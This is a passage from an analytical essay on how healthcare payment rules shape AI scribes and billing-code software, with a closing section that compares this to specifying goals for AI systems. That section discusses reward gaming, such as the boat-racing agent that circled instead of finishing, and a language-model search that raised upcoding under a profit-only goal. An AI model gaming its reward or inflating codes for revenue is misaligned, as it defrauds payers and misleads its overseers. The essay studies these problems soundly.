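Many hospitals buy scribes because their doctors want them, which is the most obvious objection to the first premise. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, told Federal Practitioner that major health organizations without scribes face "enormous pressure" from clinicians to get them. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports that earlier studies linked scribes to a significant fall in burnout. The time savings in Mass General Brigham's own study were too small to explain all of that fall, so doctors may value something about scribes that time and billing records don't capture.

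One reply, from Jain and colleagues, is that a scribe license brings in no revenue directly, so managers justify it by lower turnover, extra patients or better documentation for billing. Burnout costs a hospital money when doctors leave. But if every reason for buying software counts as financial, the first premise can't be false and we learn nothing from it. A more useful question is which features payment explains. Doctors' fatigue is enough to explain why a hospital buys a scribe that drafts notes, but not why vendors add billing-code suggestions and advertise the revenue.

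Professional duty, liability and device regulation also constrain what buyers can do. Caroline Pearson, who directs PHTI, says in Shryock (2026), *Why fee-for-service could push AI's health care costs up, not down*, that software that prescribes drugs generally has to operate under a physician's malpractice insurance. A doctor who would be liable for its mistakes has a reason to refuse even a profitable product. These constraints mostly rule products out, and payment influences the choice among the rest. But liability can also affect how products are designed, because the law tends to favor doctors who follow the usual standard of care over those who follow an AI's advice. This gives vendors a reason to build software that agrees with ordinary practice, whatever payers reward.

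### Many payers, and sometimes no bill

Most hospitals deal with several payers whose rules can conflict, so it isn't obvious that any one payer sets a hospital's goals.

*Association of Insurance Mix and Diagnostic Coding Practices in New York State* (Dragan, Desai and colleagues, 2022) found that the conflicts don't simply cancel out. The study followed 359,311 Medicaid patients who had stayed in at least two New York hospitals. Private insurers pay hospitals much more than Medicaid does, so a hospital with many privately insured patients has more to gain from good coding software and staff. The same patient received about one more diagnosis at a hospital where 40 percent of patients had private insurance than at one where 10 percent did.

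The difference was larger among people with strokes and heart attacks, who have little time to choose a hospital, which suggests that it didn't arise just because sicker patients chose the better-funded hospitals. Those hospitals also recorded more of the conditions that earlier researchers had found easy to upcode, such as depression and nerve damage, but no more of those that are hard to upcode. Dragan and colleagues didn't observe what software the hospitals bought, and wealthy hospitals might code thoroughly for other reasons. Still, the results suggest that the best-paying insurers can influence the records of patients they don't cover.

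Another objection is that payment sometimes has little effect. Accountable care organizations profit when patients need less care, yet they have been slow to adopt AI, which Pearson calls "a bit of a mystery." Her explanation is that they haven't found the evidence for these products convincing. A clinic can see within weeks whether software has increased what it bills, but an accountable care organization can tell whether software has saved money only by estimating what its patients' care would have cost without it. Two payment rules that offer the same reward could therefore have very different effects on what providers buy.

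The hardest case for the second premise is the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital system. It tried AI scribes at about 10 medical centers in late 2025 and is extending them to every facility in 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How the country's largest health system is scaling ambient AI at speed* (2026). The VHA gets most of its money from Congress. It also bills some veterans' private insurers, but that is a small reason to buy a scribe for every hospital. In *Transforming care through conversation*, VA gives its reasons as less paperwork, accurate records and more attention to patients.

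Payment explains little in this case, even if a fixed budget is also a payment rule that rewards saving labor. The VHA had 4,434 vacancies in 2025, and a hospital short of staff would want to save its doctors' time however it was funded.

### Who writes the rules

Others do much of the rule-writing that the third premise attributes to payers. The American Medical Association owns the billing codes. By January 2026 it was considering a new category for AI, including tools that need no input from a doctor, while medical societies pressed for payment that would suit physicians, according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). The same report says that CMS has largely relied on vendors' own valuations of their software. Congress sets the limits on what CMS can do. Amol Navathe, a former vice chair of MedPAC, told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University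 of Pennsylvania, that CMS may need new authority from Congress to consider clinical effectiveness when it pays for AI.

CMS still makes the final decision on Medicare's rates, and private insurers choose many of their own rules. Payers write the rules in the sense that they issue them, but those rules may reflect what a professional body, a vendor or a legislature wanted.

#### A model of provider influence

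Fooken and colleagues built a mathematical model of how this influence could affect AI. A payer makes two decisions: in what share of cases to switch coverage to care that uses AI, and how often a professional must still review those cases for a fee. Take X-rays. At first, AI helps radiologists prepare and measure images, which saves them time while they go on billing for each report. Better AI can write the whole report, and the fee for that report disappears. The radiologists' gain for each case is

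gain = savings from AI's help − (profit per report × reports lost)

Suppose AI saves $10 on an X-ray and radiologists make $20 on each report. The dollar amounts are invented, but the percentages approximate one of the paper's examples.

| X-rays AI can help with | Reports AI can replace | Savings per X-ray | Lost profit per X-ray | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 2% | $1.60 | $0.40 | $1.20 |
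| 50% | 16% | $5.00 | $3.20 | $1.80 |
| 84% | 50% | $8.40 | $10.00 | −$1.60 |
| 98% | 84% | $9.80 | $16.80 | −$7.00 |

Radiologists gain from early improvements in AI but lose from later ones. If they can influence only the coverage decision, they come to oppose better AI, and the payer adopts it less than patients would want. If they can also influence the review requirement, the payer may cover AI more widely but demand reports that aren't worth their cost to patients. In the paper's illustration, the excess is one report for every six cases once AI is moderately capable. Under a fixed payment per case, providers would instead push for too few reviews, because an extra report would take a radiologist's time and earn nothing.

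No one has yet tested the model's predictions against data. In 2020, two American radiology organizations told the FDA that they supported AI that assists radiologists but opposed AI that reads scans without a physician's confirmation. That fits the model, but the organizations also argued that AI's performance could vary from site to site, which is a good reason for review. Fooken and colleagues don't claim to know the organizations' motives. In Denmark, hospital doctors earn salaries, so radiologists don't lose fees when they read fewer X-rays. Researchers there have studied AI that reports normal chest X-rays by itself as a way to reduce radiologists' work.

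There is better evidence that providers influence payment in general. Fooken and colleagues cite research showing that medical specialties with closer ties to the committee that advises Medicare on fees get higher prices. A payer's past fees can therefore create a group with a reason and the means to influence its next rule.

### Purpose, neglect and exploitation

Even when a payment rule clearly changes what software does, the payer may not have chosen the result. The payer's responsibility depends on what it intended, what it knew and what it could have changed.

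CMS chose the blood pressure target in ACCESS deliberately, so it should answer for that choice and for harm it could foresee, such as overtreatment. The company treating a patient is still responsible for her care.

Other goals come from neglect. Navathe points out that the cost test for Medicare's new technology add-on payment may encourage developers to set high prices. The rule can have this effect even if nobody at CMS wants expensive software. A payer becomes more responsible for neglect once it knows about the problem and could fix it. Sometimes it shares that responsibility. For example, Congress set the minimum 5.9 percent cut for heavy coding in Medicare Advantage, but CMS has chosen every year not to exceed it.

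In other cases, somebody exploits the payment rule. Jain and colleagues cite allegations that FDA-cleared screening devices were used to add diagnoses to patients' records without any further care. Those who collect extra money for a sick patient without providing care deserve most of the blame, and an incentive doesn't excuse a false diagnosis.

A payer can't indefinitely blame others for exploiting a rule it could change. The HHS inspector general drew attention to unlinked chart reviews in 2019, but CMS's rule against them takes effect only in 2027. Insurers were responsible throughout for any false diagnoses they submitted, but for much of those eight years CMS was also responsible for continuing to allow unlinked chart reviews.

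### One scribe in three places

Imagine that a fee-for-service clinic, a capitated health plan and a public hospital with a fixed budget and salaried doctors all install the same AI scribe with identical instructions. Mrs. Dunn has the same conversation about her diabetes and blood pressure pills in each place. Apart from random variation, the scribe drafts the same note all three times. If the bills or final records differ, the differences come from the doctors and coders who worked from the drafts.

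This first stage can show that payment affects people. To find out whether it affects the software's goals, the three organizations would have to be free to change the scribe's settings for a year. If the claim about payers is true, the changes should look something like this:

| Organization | Settings its managers would add | What should rise |
|---|---|---|
| Fee-for-service clinic | Reminders to record details that support a higher visit level | Visit levels and the number of visits |
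| Capitated plan | Questions about chronic illnesses not yet recorded this year | Diagnoses that count toward risk scores, but not visits |
| Public hospital with a fixed budget | Shorter notes that take less time to check | Time saved, with little change in diagnoses |

The claim would be doubtful if all three chose the same settings, or if the public hospital added diagnoses as fast as the plan did. Doctors and patients also differ between these places, so researchers would need to measure changes in each one against its own earlier records.

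Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Singh and colleagues give one reason to expect the differences to emerge slowly. They argue that a doctor will almost certainly treat two similar patients alike even if their insurance differs, and that contracts influence care through what an organization builds and what its doctors get used to doing.

### Comparisons between real systems

The nearest real comparison is in *Lower comorbidity scores and severity levels in Veterans Health Administration hospitals* (Dizon, Chow and colleagues, 2024), a study of 23,594 veterans in seven states. Each had stayed in both a VHA hospital and an outside hospital in the same year, for the same broad type of illness. After adjustment for differences between patients and hospitals, VHA hospitals recorded the highest severity level in 22.1 percent of stays, while outside hospitals did so in 35.3 percent of stays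 that Medicare paid for.

Payment is a likely reason. *Assessment of the Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Model* notes that VHA hospitals receive a sum per patient and pay their clinicians salaries, so they have few incentives to code meticulously. But the lower figure isn't necessarily the accurate one. In 2016, VA auditors found correct visit codes in only 60 percent of encounters, and veterans may go to outside hospitals when they are sicker.

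Payment doesn't explain the trend as easily. Between 2012 and 2017, the share of stays at the highest level rose from 18.3 to 27.0 percent in VHA hospitals and from 30.5 to 41.1 percent under Medicare. The VHA had started its own program to improve documentation, partly because its performance ratings depend on how sick its patients look. A hospital system can therefore have a reason to record more diagnoses even when it doesn't bill for each stay.

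Norway pays its public hospitals partly by diagnosis group and partly by fixed grants. *Economic incentives and diagnostic coding in a public health care system* (Anthun, Bjørngaard and Magnussen, 2016) examined about 3.2 million stays in which an added diagnosis could move the patient to a better-paid group. Hospitals recorded complications more often in groups where complications paid more. But coding hardly changed when the price gap changed from one year to the next. A change in the gap equal to the price of an average stay was associated with a change of only 0.4 percentage points in the share of complicated cases, which is indistinguishable from zero.

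*Predicting diagnostic coding in hospitals* (Anthun, 2021) found that the share of complicated cases in Norwegian hospitals rose from 27.9 percent in 1999 to 44.0 percent in 2006 and then leveled off. The hospitals seem to have learned to code more fully under the new system without adjusting their coding to each price. Dafny found a much stronger response to changing prices in the United States, especially at for-profit hospitals. Studies of Sweden cited by Anthun and colleagues found that recorded secondary diagnoses rose more at hospitals where the payer set prices in advance (prospective payment) than at other hospitals.

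All of these data predate AI scribes, but there is newer evidence from Germany about what hospitals want software to do. In its public tender *KI-basierte Software für die automatische fallbegleitende DRG- und PEPP-Kodierung*, LMU Klinikum, the university hospital in Munich, asks for AI that codes cases automatically, withstands review and helps secure revenue. According to Hamburg Business' *Hamburg's Tiplu aiming to revolutionize medical profession*, about 400 German hospitals use coding software from the company Tiplu, which began as a way to protect hospitals' income.

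The Munich hospital and the VHA are both public, but the hospital depends on payment by diagnosis group and the VHA mostly on a budget. The hospital wrote revenue into its order for AI, while the VHA describes its scribe as a way to save time. They were buying different products, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it does show that public ownership doesn't remove the billing motive when a hospital still has to bill. Joining the insurer and the doctors in one organization doesn't remove it either, since Geruso and Layton found heavier coding in the more integrated American plans.

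### The dispute over payment as a lever

If payment has this much influence, payers could try to use it deliberately. Navathe and his coauthor Sita Kottilil favor this, warning that without incentives to improve care, AI could raise costs for no benefit or innovation could stall. Parikh and Helmchen, who warned of overuse, want payers to reward outcomes instead of volume. TechTarget's *Researchers Call for ‘Reimbursement Framework’ for Healthcare AI* describes another proposal. Its supporters say reliable payment would make it affordable to build AI that is safe, fair and less biased. These supporters include Abramoff and Roehrenbeck, both of whom have ties to companies that would receive the money.

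Jain and colleagues doubt that payment alone is enough. They want hospitals to measure a product's benefits before and after installing it, because FDA authorization can show that a product works without showing that it improves care enough to justify its price. PHTI also names professional licensing and liability as barriers that better payment wouldn't remove. A former executive of an accountable care organization said at PHTI's workshop that clinicians resisted changing how they worked even when the incentives favored new technology.

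The sharpest disagreement is about whom to pay. Sharif Vakili of Stanford argues that doctors have little reason to prescribe AI that takes away their easy visits. A doctor who bills by time also earns less when AI shortens a visit. HFMA's *Fee-for-service payment approach creates obstacles to AI adoption by physicians* (2026) reports his proposal to base payment on the complexity of care, so that doctors earn the same for a shorter visit. Katie Gilfillan of HFMA prefers this to ACCESS, which she fears will move patients with chronic illnesses from their own doctors to technology companies.

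But PHTI expects paying the same for shorter visits to raise spending. Pearson would rather the price fell as software takes over the work because, as she puts it, "technology doesn't need a living wage." A lower price would give payers the saving. Vakili's plan leaves them little of it but gives doctors a reason to use the software, which they might not have if the price fell.

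## What the case teaches about specifying goals for AI systems

A payer that wants better care has to decide what to measure and how much to pay for it. A developer training an AI system similarly has to decide what to reward. Economists worked out when such rewards backfire well before AI researchers studied the question. The economists' results help explain why hospitals and insurers responded to payment rules as they did, and why a rule that worked tolerably with human coders may work badly with software.

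### Rewarding one task among several

If a school pays teachers more when their students score well on tests, the teachers may work harder, but they may also spend less time teaching creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) used this example in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* to show that a bonus both encourages effort and shifts it toward the tasks that are measured.

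In one version of their model, an employer can measure one task but not the other. If the measure has no random error and the worker keeps putting some effort into both tasks, the best bonus is

bonus = B₁ − d × B₂

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured task, and d is how much unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. The best bonus is weaker when the measure has random error, because the worker in the model dislikes unpredictable pay.

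For example, an extra hour of documentation might be worth $50 to a payer but take half an hour away from patient care, which is worth $120 an hour. The formula gives $50 − 0.5 × $120, or −$10, so the payer should not reward documentation. If better notes made the rest of the doctor's work easier, d would be negative and the best bonus would be more than $50. The dispute over scribes is partly about whether d is positive or negative.

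Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove the stronger result that the best contract may contain no bonus even when the worker doesn't mind risk. They assume that all tasks draw on the same pool of attention, that the worker will do a reasonable amount for a flat wage, and that the job is worthless if the worker neglects the unmeasured task entirely. These assumptions fit a salaried hospital doctor fairly well, but not a worker who does nothing without a bonus.

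Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, examined contracts that pay for something other than what the employer wants. Such contracts generally fall short of the ideal even if the worker doesn't mind risk, and how far short depends on how the measure relates to the employer's real objective. A simple example shows why. A clinic has two equally large groups of patients. In the first group, each unit of effort produces one unit of health and one point on the payer's measure. In the second group, it produces a point but no health. If e units of effort cost the clinic e²/2, the payer's best bonus per point is

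average of (points × health) ÷ average of (points²) = 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.5

If the clinic finds a way to earn two points for each unit of useless effort, the best bonus falls to 0.5 ÷ 2.5, or 0.2, and the contract achieves only a fifth of the net benefit that a perfect measure would allow. A payer should therefore offer smaller bonuses for measures that are easier to raise without helping anyone.

### Goals that leave something out

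Neither employers nor AI developers can write down everything they want. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the two problems. A complete contract would set the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts fall short because nobody can foresee every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some of the facts. Rewards for AI systems fall short for similar reasons. The paper gives the example of a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points. The system learned to spin in circles around targets that earned points and never finished the race.

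Economists sometimes recommend selling the firm to the agent, who then profits from good decisions even if they aren't specified in a contract. The equivalent for an AI system would be to reward it for something closer to the organization's overall results. Capitation resembles such a sale because the insurer keeps what it saves. But the insurer doesn't bear the patient's suffering, and risk adjustment ties its income to diagnoses it reports itself.

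*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes a powerful system whose goal includes only some of the things people care about. These things compete for limited resources, so the system can always improve its score by taking resources from something the goal omits. Suppose a clinic divides nine hours among blood pressure, blood sugar and everything else, and the value of each is the square root of the hours it gets. If the payer rewards only the first two, the system can raise its score by taking hours from everything else.

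| Blood pressure | Blood sugar | Everything else | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 7 hours | 4.65 |
| 3 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours | 5.20 |
| 4.5 hours | 4.5 hours | 0 hours | 4.24 |

The reward helps at first, because the clinic had been neglecting both targets. But if the clinic keeps pursuing the reward, patients end up worse off than before the payer introduced it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two main conditions, the loss can be arbitrarily large whichever things the goal mentions. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one thing the goal omits must be able to become bad enough. The clinic example doesn't meet the second condition, because hours can't fall below zero, so its loss is limited. The theorem also assumes that the system pursues its goal as far as it can.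 Human staff rarely do, because they get tired, have other interests, or think they have done enough.

People can avoid the loss by regularly revising the goal, but only under three conditions. The system may sacrifice something the goal omits only to gain on something the goal mentions. At each revision, people must name the things that matter most at that moment. And the system must change the world slowly enough for people to react.

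### The same rule before and after software

A small model shows how software might affect a payment rule. A doctor works 40 hours a week and earns $3 for each minute spent on patients. The doctor can also bill some visits at a higher level than is justified, which earns an extra $40 per visit but requires m minutes to write a supporting note. The $40 is the rounded difference between codes 99213 and 99214 ($40.42), and the other numbers are invented.

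The more often the doctor does this, the likelier an audit becomes. With x unsupported codes in a week, the chance of an audit is x ÷ 400. An audit costs the doctor $200 for each of these codes, including repayment, so the expected cost is

(x ÷ 400) × $200 × x = 0.5x²

The doctor's weekly gain from unsupported codes is therefore

40x − 3mx − 0.5x²

The gain is largest when one more code would add nothing, which happens at

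x = 40 − 3m

| Time to write up each code | Unsupported codes a week | Overbilling | Time taken from patients | Doctor's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes, by hand | 4 | $160 | 48 minutes | $8 |
| 5 minutes, with some help | 25 | $1,000 | 125 minutes | $312.50 |
| 1 minute, almost automatic | 37 | $1,480 | 37 minutes | $684.50 |

When the doctor writes everything by hand, cheating brings in $8 a week. The work deters the doctor much more than the audits do, because each unsupported code takes $36 worth of the doctor's time and adds an average of only $2 in expected audit costs. The payer might mistakenly credit the audits. Once software cuts the work to one minute, the doctor's best response is to bill nine times as many unsupported codes, even though the fee, the audits and the penalty haven't changed.

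Software that helps only somewhat with coding reduces doctors' time with patients, because doctors add so many more codes, but software that does nearly all the work slightly increases it. A clinic could therefore truthfully report that its software lets doctors spend longer with patients, even though its overbilling has risen ninefold.

To get back to four unsupported codes a week, the payer would have to make audits about nine times as likely or as costly, or cut the extra fee from $40 to $7. The change could also be more sudden than the table shows. If the expected penalty were $5 per unsupported code, however many the doctor billed, a doctor writing by hand would lose $1 on each and bill none, while a doctor using the fastest software would make $32 on each and upcode every possible visit.

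The same thing can happen with a reward for any AI system. People may judge the reward safe because the current system is too weak or too slow to exploit it, and then use the same reward for a more capable system.

This model leaves out doctors' consciences and their concern for their reputations. It treats every added code as false, although much of what scribes and coding AI add may correct undercoding, which software also makes easier. It ignores the price of the software and assumes that auditors never get better tools. It also assumes that the doctor chooses each code separately, when a vendor or manager may set one threshold for thousands of visits. The model is better evidence about the direction of the change than about its size. The UCSF study of scribes found only a modest rise in billing per visit, far short of a ninefold increase.

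### Closing one route and opening another

The doctor in this model can game the rule in only one way. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Medi-Sim, a simulated hospital where teams of clinicians have five ways: they can change billing codes, choose easier patients, make patients wait, put more or less effort into each case, and decide who gets a bed. An administrator sets the rules, including how much the teams care about profit and about patients' health, how large their bonuses are, and which results earn them. Fixed formulas govern the teams' choices. For example, a team picks a billing code by weighing the added payment against the expected audit penalty and an ethical cost.

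The table gives averages over 30 runs of 200 periods each. Funds are in the simulator's own units.

| What the teams care about | Upcoding rate | Complex patients turned away | Simple patients turned away | Final funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly profit | 22.6% | 18.2% | 0.0% | 5,452 |
| Profit and health equally | 8.0% | 15.7% | 0.2% | 3,487 |
| Mostly health | 2.7% | 2.6% | 7.8% | 15 |

The teams in the middle row postponed care for 29 percent of complex patients and only 1 percent of simple ones, even though that row looks like a sensible compromise. The hospital's measured performance also tended to rise when patients' true health fell (a correlation of −0.66). In another set of runs, bigger bonuses made this worse, moving the correlation from −0.45 with no bonuses to −0.84 with the largest.

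Wang and colleagues then varied the audits. In the hospital that weighted profit and health equally, going from no audits to the heaviest ones cut the upcoding rate from 63.6 to 0.1 percent but more than doubled the teams' preference for simple patients. Profit was still part of their goal, and since they could no longer raise it by changing codes, they relied more on choosing patients. A payer that measured only billing accuracy would have judged the audits a complete success.

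Medi-Sim is not calibrated to any real hospital. Wang and colleagues took the five responses from health economics, so profit pressure unsurprisingly leads to upcoding in their simulator, and the size of each shift depends on their formulas. Coding also takes no labor in Medi-Sim, so it can't show what happens when software reduces the labor of coding. Its most useful result is that audits can shift gaming to other behaviors, which a payer could check for by tracking refusals and waiting times alongside bills.

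#### Searching for better rules

In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues used a language model to search for better rules. The model proposed changes to a short program, the simulator scored each version, and the search kept the best ones. Scores rose with the hospital's funds and reputation and fell with upcoding, rejected patients and unsafe waits. Compared with a program written to maximize profit, the best-scoring program reduced the upcoding rate from 75.8 percent to zero and rejections from 6.8 to 3.3 percent, while keeping three-quarters of the funds.

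This result is less impressive than it sounds. One of the programs the researchers supplied at the start already had no upcoding and nearly the same funds, so the search mainly reduced rejections, from 5.8 to 3.3 percent. When the search started from a single neutral program, it found nothing better. The search could also rewrite parts of the providers' behavior. The winning program stops upcoding by subtracting 100 points from any code that greatly exaggerates a patient's complexity, a penalty that outweighs every other consideration. Medicare can't edit a hospital's decisions like this, but a hospital or its software vendor could put a similar limit into coding AI.

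### Language models with a revenue target

In the two-task model, a person decides to cheat. If a clinic gave a language model a revenue target and let it code visits by itself, the language model might make that decision instead.

One of the Medi-Sim searches comes close to testing whether a model would break a rule to reach a target. When Wang and colleagues set the search to maximize profit and removed the penalty for violations, the upcoding rate rose from 75.8 to 80.7 percent. The language model did not do this unprompted, since the researchers had asked for profit and started it from a program that already upcoded heavily. It edited formulas, never read a patient's chart, and had no instruction against upcoding. The result therefore shows only what a search does when profit is its sole goal. The boat-racing system found its trick without anyone suggesting it, but no rule of the game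 forbade going in circles.

A direct test would give a coding model the same charts under three sets of instructions. The first would tell it only to follow the official guidelines. The second would add that the clinic needs to average, say, $130 a visit. The third would order it to raise codes whether or not the chart supports them. If the second set produced more unsupported codes than the first, the target alone would have led the model to break the rules. The third would instead measure how often the model obeys an improper order. Researchers should use charts on which several experts agree, because otherwise they couldn't tell a violation from a difference of opinion. They could test insurers' software the same way by giving it a target for refusals.

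### Remedies and what they cost

#### Paying for treatment instead of diagnosis

A payer could stop paying for a recorded illness unless somebody treats it. Mrs. Dunn's insurer would then get nothing for finding heart failure in an old chart, and would have to arrange tests or medication before collecting its $4,940. In the two-task model, each added code would take at least $48 of the doctor's time if it required 15 minutes of unpaid care. That is more than the $40 fee, so no unsupported code would be worth billing.

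The requirement also has drawbacks for patients. It rewards treatment that some of them don't need, and a cheap prescription may be enough to satisfy it. It doesn't pay for illnesses that a doctor rightly only monitors, such as some cases of mild anemia. It can also disadvantage people who have trouble getting care, as the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did when it treated low spending as a sign of good health. The requirement works best for serious illnesses that nearly always need treatment.

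#### Withheld payment and falling prices

ACCESS already withholds half of its payment until companies report results, and insurers covering 165 million Americans have pledged to adopt a similar structure by 2028, according to PHTI. Withholding payment works only as well as the measure used to release it, and it is harder on small clinics that need the cash to pay their staff.

Participants in PHTI's workshop on clinical AI also proposed prices that start high enough to encourage adoption and then fall as use spreads and costs decline. A lower price weakens the reward for gaming, but a cut from $40 to $7 in the two-task model would also take $33 from every doctor who bills the higher level honestly, including those without software. Participants in PHTI's workshop on administrative AI suggested a narrower version, in which payers would adjust prices for the higher visit levels only at practices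 where coding intensity has suddenly increased. That spares most honest doctors, but it misses clinics that have always upcoded and treats a clinic that has corrected years of undercoding the same as one that has started to cheat.

#### Random chart audits

Unlike audits that target suspicious bills, audits of randomly chosen charts give an unbiased estimate of how often a provider's codes lack support. Software also can't learn to avoid random audits by making bills look ordinary.

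Audits are expensive if the payer recovers money only on the charts it reads. A doctor using the fastest software in the two-task model gains $37 from each unsupported code. If the penalty is $200, an auditor would have to check more than 18.5 percent of higher-level visits to remove that gain. At $45 a review, this would cost the payer an average of over $8 per higher-level visit, including those coded correctly. The payer could review far fewer charts by applying a sample's error rate to all of a provider's bills, but the estimate would be rough. If 10 of 100 randomly chosen charts fail, the true rate could easily be between 4 and 16 percent, so some providers would repay too much.

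Coders also disagree about what a chart supports, and Medi-Sim suggests that gaming may move elsewhere. But random audits address false coding more directly than the other remedies.

#### Scoring overcoding and undercoding equally

A buyer or regulator could test coding AI on charts that experts have coded and count a dollar billed in error the same as a dollar missed. Under that scoring, the software should propose a $40 code only if the chart is more likely than not to support it. If an unsupported code carries a 5 percent chance of a $200 penalty, it still earns $30 on average, so software that maximizes revenue would propose it however weak the evidence.

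The test should count errors in each direction separately, as in a trial of scribes. The main expense is the experts' time, and their disagreements affect the results. A customer could also change the settings after the software passed, so someone would have to repeat the test on the version in use.

#### Disclosing fees and tuning targets

Some participants in PHTI's administrative workshop wanted providers to disclose when AI helped produce a bill. This would reveal little. In a survey that PHTI cites, every large health system that responded had adopted AI for clinical documentation, so nearly all of their bills might carry that disclosure.

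A more useful disclosure would cover how the vendor earns its fee, what instructions the software follows, and which results the vendor and customer use to judge it. An auditor could then start with vendors that take a share of added revenue. These documents could also show what managers knew, which matters under the False Claims Act. Vendors would object to revealing trade secrets, and some would rewrite a revenue target as a target for "complete documentation." Disclosure does not stop upcoding by itself, so it depends on a regulator with the staff to read what companies submit.

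#### Revising the rules more often

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on revision supports updating goals frequently, but Medicare fits the theorem's conditions poorly. CMS revises its prices far more slowly than vendors can change their software. The theorem also requires people to observe what happens to the things a goal leaves out, and a payer sees mainly bills.

Faster revision also creates problems, because clinics have to retrain staff and reprogram software, and companies can't plan. An investor at PHTI's clinical workshop welcomed the ten-year life of ACCESS because "capital flees uncertainty." Each revision also invites lobbying. CMS dropped its 2027 update of Medicare Advantage weights after a record number of comments. A payer could reduce this problem by announcing in advance a formula that automatically lowers the price of a diagnosis when its use grows much faster than the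 treatment that normally goes with it. But providers would know the formula and could game the treatment measure too.

### Where the comparison with contracts breaks down

Contract theory usually deals with a self-interested party who responds to pay. In medicine, that party is usually an organization or a doctor, and the software is one of their tools. Medicare's price for a heart failure diagnosis has no effect on a language model unless a person introduces it through a label, a prompt or a choice between versions. So regulators could forbid a clinic to give its coding software a revenue target, even though they can't stop a doctor from knowing what a visit pays.

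Training also differs from a contract because it helps determine what a model pursues, while a contract offers incentives to a person who already has wants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that the designer sets an AI system's goal, so in principle the two have no conflict. A conflict arises when the stated reward differs from what the designer meant. The flat wage that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend has no exact equivalent in training, because a doctor on a fixed salary still looks after patients but a model learns nothing from a reward that never changes. The nearest equivalent is to leave revenue out of training and use experts' judgments instead.

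People fill the gaps in a contract with what they know about acceptable behavior. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around one that is in the way because breaking it could bring a bill, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience. A robot with the same reward would knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that a lasting solution will require AI systems that can consult human norms outside their stated goal. Today's language models start with more knowledge of these norms than the robot had, because they have learned from a vast amount of human writing, including arguments about honesty. But a model that knows a norm may still not follow it when prompted to pursue revenue.

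A developer can also train a model to refuse. Coding AI could decline to propose any diagnosis that nobody evaluated or treated, regardless of what the customer writes in the prompt or how much the code pays. The 100-point penalty in Medi-Sim works similarly. This is an advantage over human coders, whose employers can pressure them one at a time. But the model needs a clear rule for when to refuse, and cases like Mrs. Dunn's low sodium don't provide one. If the developer makes the rule too strict, the model will leave real illnesses off the bills of every clinic that uses it. And a clinic that loses $40 with each refusal can switch to a vendor whose software refuses less, unless audits or penalties make the more permissive product cost more than it earns.
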